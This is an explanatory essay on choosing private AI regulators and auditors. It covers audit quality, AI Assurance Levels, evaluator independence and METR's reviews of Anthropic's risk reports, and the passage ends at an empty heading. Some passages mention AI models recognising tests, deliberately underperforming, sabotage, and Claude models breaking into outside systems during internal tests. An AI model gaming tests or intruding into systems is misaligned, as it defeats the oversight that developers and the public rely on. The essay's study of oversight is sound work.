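# Choosing a private AI regulator: the candidates, their independence and how far they must be trusted

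## The job to be filled: what a private AI regulator would do

A private AI regulator is a non-government body that sets or enforces safety requirements for developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. Its authority comes from a government licence or an agreement within the industry. Other industries already work partly this way. Accounting firms audit company accounts, and in the United States an industry-run body, FINRA, disciplines stockbrokers. Choosing a private regulator for AI became a practical question in September 2026, when six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but nobody has settled who may do that work.

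Most of the organisations that check developers today have far less power than a regulator, but this is hard to tell from the terms used to describe their work. Elliot Jones, a researcher who interviewed people at developers and at independent assessors, told Lawfare that some of them use "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably, some treat audits as a kind of evaluation, and others treat evaluations as a kind of audit. Someone choosing an organisation does better to ask what it can do when the developer disagrees with it than to rely on its title.

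### Five jobs and their powers

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model in three weeks. Its own tests show that, without filters, the model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Its engineers have added filters to block requests for such help, and they think the filters work.

An **evaluator** measures what the model can do or tends to do. Here it would spend some days attacking the filters, and it might find a way through. It would tell the developer, and publish the finding if their agreement allows. It has no further power, so the developer can repair the filters, dispute the method or release on schedule. Often the developer also decides whether the evaluator sees the model at all. Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, says several companies have voluntarily provided access before release. Making the test compulsory by law would not by itself give the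 evaluator a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed US framework centred on a mandatory pre-release test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block the release under that proposal, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

An **auditor** starts from a developer's claim or promise and checks it against stated criteria. Suppose the developer's policy is to release no model of this kind until outside experts have spent two weeks failing to break the filters. The auditor would ask whether the two weeks happened, who the experts were, and whether the executive who approved the release had seen the results. The auditor can refuse to sign a favourable conclusion, but this delays nothing unless someone, such as a board, an insurer or a large customer, is waiting for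 the signature. The audit's scope matters as much. If the contract covers only the security of the developer's computers, the auditor can issue a clean report without looking at the filters. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may read a favourable report on a few controls as approval of the whole system.

A **certifier** grants or withholds a mark. Desai describes a recent case in which the accountants' body AICPA and the AI certification company AIUC pair SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's security controls, with a certificate for AI agents that involves retesting every quarter. In the example, a certifier could refuse its mark until the filters hold, and withdraw it if they later fail. The developer could still release the model without the mark, but would lose the customers who insist on one. If a law or government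 purchasing rule required the mark, refusal would shut the developer out of that market.

A **self-regulatory organisation** writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them, under a public agency's supervision. It could ban members from releasing a model with this weakness, order the developer to delay release, and fine or expel it for going ahead. But these powers apply only to members, so a developer that dislikes an order can resign unless the law makes membership a condition of doing business.

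A **licensed private regulator** operates under a contract with the developer and a licence from the government. It can set technical requirements, monitor the developer and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines. In the example, it could require working filters as a condition of release. The developer could move to a rival regulator, but the law would require it to have a contract with one. Several US proposals would license a similar body, the independent verification organisation, which verifies that AI systems meet specified safety outcomes.

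### The argument for regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose the licensed private regulator in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is at Anthropic, which their scheme would regulate. They first circulated the idea in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2.

Proponents of private AI regulators begin with what they call a technical deficit, meaning that legislatures and agencies cannot turn a word like "safe" into technical requirements fast enough to keep up with the industry. The EU's AI Act and the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST both call for developers to identify and reduce risks, but neither specifies an acceptable level of risk or a way to measure it. Almost every government has hoped that technical standards bodies would supply these details.

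Hadfield and Clark think this hope is misplaced, partly because the standards leave too much undefined. The main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to set objectives such as fairness but lets the company decide what they mean. Their deeper objection is that standards bodies lack democratic accountability. These bodies began by setting standards for things like screw threads and steel rails, where the public mainly needed the parts to fit together. After repeated explosions of riverboat boilers, a private institute could write the safety standard in 1836 without controversy because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. How much risk a society should accept in return for how much benefit is a political question, yet most of the engineers who write international standards work for the companies that will adopt them. Safety testing inside AI companies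 has the same problem because, even if the testers are excellent, executives who are not accountable to voters decide what counts as good enough.

In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government chooses the outcomes, either as a number (such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle, and private regulators invent the methods for achieving them. The government licenses regulators that can show their methods work, continues to audit them, and can restrict, suspend or revoke a licence. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they may choose which one and may switch. Regulators then compete on cost and efficiency but, at least in theory, not on leniency, because they must all achieve the same outcomes to stay in business.

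The case for private regulators, which the government would still have to supervise, is mostly about investment. Hadfield and Clark expect that checking advanced AI will itself take advanced AI, which somebody has to pay to develop, and they think public agencies are poor at taking that financial risk. A compulsory market would attract capital, along with engineers who now work for AI developers. It would also shrink the government's task. In their illustration, an agency would supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

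They apply the scheme to the risk in the example above. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts decides which companies get a licence. At first the group applies only a general principle: the company's testing must warrant "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks on the model would not help non-state groups make biological toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" means, and set more specific requirements as they see how the licensed companies perform.

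This example also shows where the theory is weakest. A government can compare regulators by counting their clients' car crashes, but it cannot do the same with bioweapon attacks, and waiting for attacks to happen would be unacceptable. The experts would have to judge the testing methods directly, which takes much of the technical skill that the theory assumes governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more expertise. If the experts judge badly, regulators no longer face a common standard and can compete for clients by being lenient.

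The small number of customers is also a problem. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could hardly sustain a competitive market, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some. Six companies signed the September promise to the White House, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. Regulatory markets look more workable for AI in hiring or banking, where there are thousands of firms and officials can count the outcomes, than for a handful of frontier developers.

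### The case for public bodies

The simplest objection to private oversight is that a company can end it. If an evaluator works only by invitation, the company can stop inviting it, so the evaluator is an adviser even if it is called a regulator. Hardin's *White House working group on AI* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, on the news that the White House was considering government oversight of testing before release. Aguirre called it a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". Private oversight could also be worse than useless. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, says that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. After an accident, for example, a developer could cite a favourable report in its defence.

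Governments also have knowledge and facilities that private testers lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing facilities as things that "no private company can replicate". This advantage is close to decisive in the case of the developer with the leaky filters, because somebody has to judge whether the model's instructions would work, and much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

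Hadfield and Clark themselves cite the two worst cases of delegation in other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies graded securities without formal government oversight and were legally protected from liability for their errors. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and before the 737 MAX crashes, government inspectors repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate.

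The first objection is right about evaluators and auditors who work under voluntary agreements. It applies much less to a licensed regulator, because a developer can switch regulators but must always have one. It still applies somewhat, because a regulator that fears losing a client to a more lenient rival has a reason to be lenient too, and only government supervision counteracts this.

Existing public bodies also have problems with capacity and openness. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the proposed CAISI test would bind developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the US government agreed a voluntary framework for frontier models with the major companies in August 2026 and kept the document private. A month later, advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release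 of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish it. When officials apply criteria that outsiders cannot read, the public has to trust them much as it would have to trust a private firm.

China offers some evidence against the claim that states cannot write technical rules. Hadfield and Clark report that a committee of its standards administration set numerical limits for generative AI, requiring a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. These limits are concrete, but they are a weak guard against the attacker in the example, who needs only one wording that works. Private capacity is also limited. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

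Boeing and the rating agencies are the hardest cases to answer because they show governments failing to supervise the bodies they had delegated to. Hadfield and Clark admit that their model cannot supply political will. A government unwilling to regulate developers will probably not be strict with the developers' regulators either. Both sides of this argument therefore need a government prepared to compel AI companies, and the present US administration prefers not to. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, when the administration presented its agreement with the industry, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

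### The accord and its deadlines

That agreement is the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

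The accord contains four commitments and originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates, and the table shows them beside the commitments as Mascellino describes them.

| Commitment in the accord | Step agreed in December | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
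| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into other systems | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| The same controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
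| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The commitment to outside scrutiny is loose in several ways. "Auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs, so one company could hire a firm to review its paperwork, another could hire a laboratory to attack its models, and both would have kept the commitment. Desai notes that the accord does not define who qualifies, explain what independence requires or set a rule for conflicts of interest. Stan adds that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The developer in the example could therefore meet every deadline and still release its model on schedule. By 31 December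 it would have hired an auditor or evaluator, but the work might not have started, and the findings would eventually go to a committee of the developer's own board.

### The trust problem

Anthropic has gone further than the accord by letting outsiders in. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This is a sensible way to handle secrets, but readers of those results cannot examine the evidence and repeat the work.

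Publishing the evidence would be of limited help, because few readers could use it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Frontier Model Forum adds that without technical standards, assessors design their tests differently, which makes the results hard to compare. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what evaluators working inside a developer should see or how they should report it. Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consultancy, for that work, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company has said pooled or government funding would be better.

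The public, the government and the developer's customers cannot check the developer's safety work, because the evidence is secret and few people have the skill to assess it. They have to rely on a checker, and for the same reasons they cannot check the checker's work either. The checker often depends on the developer for its fee, its access to the models and its next contract. Suppose the checker in the example reports that it found no serious weakness in the filters. The report would read the same whether the filters were sound, the checker had tested them badly, the developer had withheld relevant evidence, or the checker had found a serious weakness and decided not to mention it.

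## Setting the criteria for the job

A clean report on a company's accounts leaves the same doubt as one on a model's filters: the auditor may have missed a problem, or found it and kept quiet. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, proposed a definition of audit quality that pulls these two cases apart. It is the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. That makes it the product of two numbers:

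quality = (chance of finding the problem) × (chance of reporting it, once found)

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose two candidates want the job of checking the filters. One is a team of former frontier researchers who would find a serious weakness 90 percent of the time. But they depend on the developer for most of their income and would report what they found only 40 percent of the time, so the quality of their audit is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. The other is a university group that would find the weakness 60 percent of the time and report what it found 80 percent of the time. Its audit is better, at 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, even though the group is less skilled. The researchers should work on their independence, because raising their reporting rate by ten percentage points would add 0.09 to their score, while raising their detection rate by the same amount would add only 0.04. The university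 group should work on its skill, since the same ten-point increase would add 0.08 for detection and 0.06 for reporting.

Neither audit is very good. If a reader initially sees a 50 percent chance of a serious weakness, and neither candidate raises false alarms, a clean report from the university group should lower that estimate only to about 34 percent. A clean report from the researchers should lower it only to about 39 percent.

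Nobody can put numbers on these two chances for a real auditor. The chance of reporting is the harder one, because a finding that the auditor suppresses leaves no public trace. The two chances also affect each other, since an auditor who expects trouble for reporting a problem has a reason not to look hard. The definition is still a good guide to what to ask of a candidate.

### Six criteria and how to check them

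An auditor's expertise, access and capacity determine whether it finds the problem, and its independence mostly determines whether it reports what it finds. Accountability for errors affects both. Whether the report makes any difference depends on whether people who distrust the developers accept the auditor.

A candidate needs the expertise to understand how models behave and how tests of them can mislead. A model may behave well only because it has recognised the test, or may deliberately underperform, and a tester who does not know this will record a pass. Agents pair a model with other software, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, that someone who tests only the model may miss what the surrounding software adds. Checking the developer's decisions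 takes different skills. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand attacks and model behaviour while assurance professionals understand internal controls, and that neither background qualifies someone for the whole job.

Credentials are weak evidence that a candidate can do the job in such a young field. The chooser could instead give the candidate a model whose weaknesses the chooser already knows, and count how many the candidate finds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) suggests measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This is worth doing, although auditors who share a blind spot will also agree. Both checks are limited when applied to the risk that a model escapes human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that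 developers may simply have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks. The chooser should mark down a candidate who promises a confident answer about it.

Access matters because even a skilled auditor can learn little from the public product alone. To judge the filters in the example, an auditor needs the model with the filters switched off (to learn what they block), the records of earlier attacks and time with the engineers. One way to check access is to have the candidate list what it would need to see to answer the question, then compare that list with what the developer offers. Brundage and colleagues add that if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the developer, as financial auditing standards already require.

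Even when an assessor has good access, readers may not see the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of such a report have to rely more on the other criteria.

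The staff and computing capacity an auditor needs are easy to underestimate. To review just the chemical and biological section of one Anthropic risk report, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio received 110 pages of supplementary material and asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). A candidate should therefore name the people who will do the work, say how many hours each has free and show a computing budget large enough to repeat the developer's tests. If the developer supplies the computers, the auditor also needs some assurance that the developer cannot watch the tests and prepare for them. Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in capacity over five years, though trained staff may take longer to secure than money.

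A later section covers independence, so two checks are enough here. The first is the share of the candidate's income that comes from a single developer. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions usually start to worry at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, and that auditors of frontier AI may struggle to stay below this because there are so few developers to work for. The second is the candidate's record of publishing things that a client disliked. A candidate with no such record may have had clients who gave it nothing to criticize, but the chooser can't tell whether that is the reason.

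Accountability means that somebody can penalize the auditor for a bad audit. DeAngelo expected larger audit firms to do better work because they have more to lose. This is an argument for the big consultancies, but only if someone is likely to catch their bad audits. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings, and they want an oversight body that can take away an auditor's credentials. They also see a danger in too much liability. Auditors are far poorer than developers, and one that could lose everything in a lawsuit may turn down the riskiest systems, which most need checking. The chooser should ask who could punish each candidate, and for what. If a candidate risks only its reputation, the chooser should also ask how anyone would learn of its mistakes.

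DeAngelo's definition refers to quality as the market judges it, so acceptance matters too. A report that convinces only people who already trusted the developer changes very little. Before appointing anyone, a chooser can ask several of the developer's critics whether they would believe a favourable finding from each candidate and, if not, what would have to change. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it lacks independence, staff, and any authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Such specific objections are useful because a budget could deal with the staffing and a contract or a law could deal with the authority. Some critics will never be satisfied, and their objections should not decide the matter. Popularity should not make up for a lack of skill either, since people would believe a popular auditor's clean reports even if it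 were unable to find problems.

DeAngelo's two chances are multiplied together, so a very low score on either ruins the audit, however high the other is. Averaging marks across the six criteria would hide this, so it is safer to set a minimum for each and compare only the candidates who meet them all. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford paper on choosing organisations to write AI tests, takes a similar approach. It uses nine criteria and sorts candidates in two steps to find those that are both capable and suitable.

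### The four AI Assurance Levels

How fully a candidate must meet each criterion depends on how certain the audit has to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for specifying that certainty. A level describes how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that the developer's safeguards are very poor. The paper gives its cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

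| Level and duration | Can detect | Cannot detect | Who may audit | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited assurance: a few weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | One evaluator or a small team, with standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
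| AAL-2, moderate assurance: months at least | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accredited evaluators, perhaps with specialist subcontractors, who have several sources of income and observe cooling-off periods between jobs | $1 million or more |
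| AAL-3, high assurance: several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Several accredited auditors, under an oversight body, with payment from someone other than the developer | Several million dollars a year |
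| AAL-4, very high assurance: continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs and systems with their safeguards removed | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Accredited lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes, but they assume the developer is not actively deceiving them. In the example, an AAL-1 team might attack the filters for three weeks and report that it failed to get through, but it would be taking the developer's word that customers will get the same filters. An AAL-2 team would check that. It could still miss a version of the model that the developer runs internally without filters, if nobody mentioned it and it fell outside the sample. At AAL-3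 the auditor can look anywhere and has records of how the developer uses its computers, so a large hidden system should show up. At AAL-4 the auditor assumes the developer is trying hard to cheat, and inspects the hardware.

Most of the outside checking so far belongs near the bottom of this scale. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their similar review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not. The METR team that now works inside Anthropic sees much more. But 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture unless someone inside the company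 approves an exception, whereas AAL-3 calls for full access to every model.

Some of the scale's designers could earn money from it. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SaferAI, the AI Underwriting Company and UL Solutions, all of which are possible auditors or certifiers. These organisations would gain from the paper's call for many more audits, and the lighter independence rules at AAL-1 suit those that already work at that level. This is a reason to get a second opinion on the costs. It is less of a reason to doubt the column on what each level cannot detect, because that column lists the defects of a service that some authors' employers might sell.

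### Choosing the level from the decision

An audit is worth paying for if it reduces expected harm by more than its fee. Suppose that moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 costs an extra $500,000, and that releasing the model with broken filters would do $1 billion of harm. The deeper audit is worth the extra money if it cuts the chance of that mistake by more than 0.05 percentage points. The fee should therefore rarely determine how deep an audit to choose for a frontier model. Time is a harder constraint. The developer in the example wants to release in three weeks and AAL-2 takes months, so the auditor would need to have started long before the model was finished.

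The level of assurance needed also depends on how much the developer would gain by cheating. A business choosing a model to sort its customers' emails can switch if the model disappoints, so an AAL-1 report is probably enough. A board deciding whether to release the model in the example needs AAL-2, because it must know that the tested filters are the ones in use and that the promised two weeks of attacks took place. A government that relies on a developer's promise to delay a large training run needs AAL-3, because the developer could gain a lead over its rivals by secretly breaking it. Brundage and colleagues reserve AAL-4 for cases such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

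Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, perhaps defined as those that have come within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. A government that needs AAL-3 but can get only AAL-2 can treat the developer's promise as unverified, or ask for a smaller promise that an AAL-2 auditor can check. Either would be better than accepting the AAL-2 report as verification of the original promise.

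### Anthropic's list and a rival to it

Anthropic published its own criteria in October 2026, when it announced METR's new access. It wants evaluators to have expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations fail, and enough authority to assess the risks properly. It also wants them to be free to publish what they observe and conclude, and to be independent, which it defines as holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally. These criteria cover both halves of DeAngelo's definition, while the accord does not.

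It also leaves out three of the six criteria above: a minimum of staff or computing power, a penalty when an evaluator gets something badly wrong, and acceptance by people who distrust Anthropic. The definition of independence is also hard to apply. Anthropic provides METR's team with equipment, desks and all the information it sees, so on a strict reading any embedded evaluator depends on the company operationally. Anthropic may intend a looser reading, but then someone has to decide how much dependence is too much, and for now that is Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, the company aims to finish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on what governments could do for embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

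A rival list, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared a month earlier. It is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the heads of several evaluators. They ask for several evaluators at each developer, with different viewpoints and freedom to disagree in public, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. They are also stricter about independence and would exclude any organisation that has "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. A large consultancy that earns a small part of its income from installing a developer's products could pass Anthropic's test but fail this one. The stricter rule is better for a lead auditor, because the consultancy would want to keep the developer as a client even if it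 could easily survive the loss. But some signatories compete with consultancies for this work and would benefit from the rule.

### Expertise against independence

Expertise and independence are hard to find in the same evaluator. People mostly learn how frontier models work by building them, so those best able to find a problem have often worked for a developer, or have friends who do. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the evaluators' staff, funders and history overlap heavily with the industry's, and gives the example of Page Hedley, who leads the standards organisation Guidelight and used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI developers. Gyges, who quotes the disclosure,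 thinks the rules for accountants, if they applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw from judging Anthropic.

Defenders of the evaluators reply that expertise is rare, and that critics should point to particular bad decisions instead of personal connections. They are partly right, because a rule that excluded everyone with a connection would leave very few people able to do the work. But the bad decision that matters most here is not reporting something, and outsiders would not normally learn of it. Critics could therefore be right and still be unable to give an example.

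The conflict is most severe for the risk of losing control of a model, where the relevant experience is concentrated in a few companies and, if Cotra is right about the methods, the result of an assessment depends heavily on personal judgement. It is milder for computer security, which already has an established profession of outside testers, and for biological risks, where much of the knowledge needed to judge them comes from biology and government.

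A chooser can also ask what each tie contributes to an audit. People who have worked at a developer learn things that are useful in an audit, and friendships with former colleagues come with that experience. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. Job negotiations teach an evaluator nothing useful, so a chooser can forbid ties of this kind and lose little expertise. Shares are harder to forbid, because many experts hold them and a former employee of a private company may be unable to sell quickly.

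Where ties to the developer do come with expertise, Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the work. The lead auditor would hold no shares in the developer, and recent employees would work under the lead as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. Suppose the former researchers from the start of this section worked under a lead as free to report as the university group. If the lead saw everything the researchers found, the quality of the audit would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, which is twice what the researchers would manage alone. But if the researchers withheld findings from the lead as often as they would have from the public, the quality would fall to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.29, which is worse than either candidate alone. So the lead needs the raw test records as well as the researchers' summary, and enough skill to read them.

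## Specialist AI evaluators and their records

A lead auditor able to read raw test records would probably come from one of the few organisations that already test frontier models. The best known are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio and Irregular, while Goodfire, FAR.AI and Gray Swan do narrower work. Their published work is better evidence than a credential, but it is mostly evidence of skill, because it doesn't show what they chose to leave out.

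### METR

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. In December 2023 it separated from the research centre that started it, and it has since tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies had no right to approve the report. METR considers this an improvement on earlier agreements, but warns that it did not design the exercise to hold the companies firmly to account.

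METR's pre-release tests have been quick. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a rough upper limit on the model's abilities. METR could not find the limit, and the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

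For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a similar reliance on OpenAI, whose answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence in its test of GPT-5. These methods are sensible when time is short, but a developer willing to give false answers could have misled METR.

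An evaluator with this much inside information also has to protect it. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe. Since October 2025, METR has published five reviews of these reports or of single sections of them. It has usually agreed that the risk was low but disputed how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

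The earliest review covered sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic called this risk "very low but not negligible" for its 2025 models. It showed METR (2025) the full and redacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. When Anthropic made its case about sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) objected mainly that the model might have behaved well because it recognised Anthropic's tests.

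The sharpest dispute came in May 2026, over Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) answered that the survey proved little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

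METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. Anthropic then planned corrections. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drops the complaint about the miscount but still finds the evidence inadequate.

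This is good evidence that METR will criticise a developer in public. But some of the evidence that reassured METR existed only because people had already been using the model. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release would have had little more than the argument METR found inadequate.

Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems from "very low" to "low" after some of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes to their lightweight review of that section after Anthropic commented, but these did not alter their conclusions. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the result as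 doubt about the method but agreement that the risk was low.

METR went much deeper on another section, about an early warning sign that Anthropic had chosen for itself. The sign was that progress had reached twice the pace it had before AI began to speed up the work. METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time people inside the company for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

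Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the confidential version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the warning threshold.

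METR also made its own estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. AP (2026) reported only that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Because the results vary this much, a developer that chooses its own analysis can stay below its threshold without publishing a false number. It has much less freedom to do so if an outsider can rerun the analysis.

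Readers cannot do the same with the redacted evidence. Anthropic withheld it, saying it could help rival developers, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR did publish a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Its verdict on the July models did not appear until November, so if the models had crossed the threshold, the outside warning would have come almost four months late.

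Preparing for one of the reviews had an unplanned benefit, because it exposed a problem before the outside reviewer had read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three cases of Claude breaking into outside systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

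Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could also ask for such reviews without waiting for management. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not used it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

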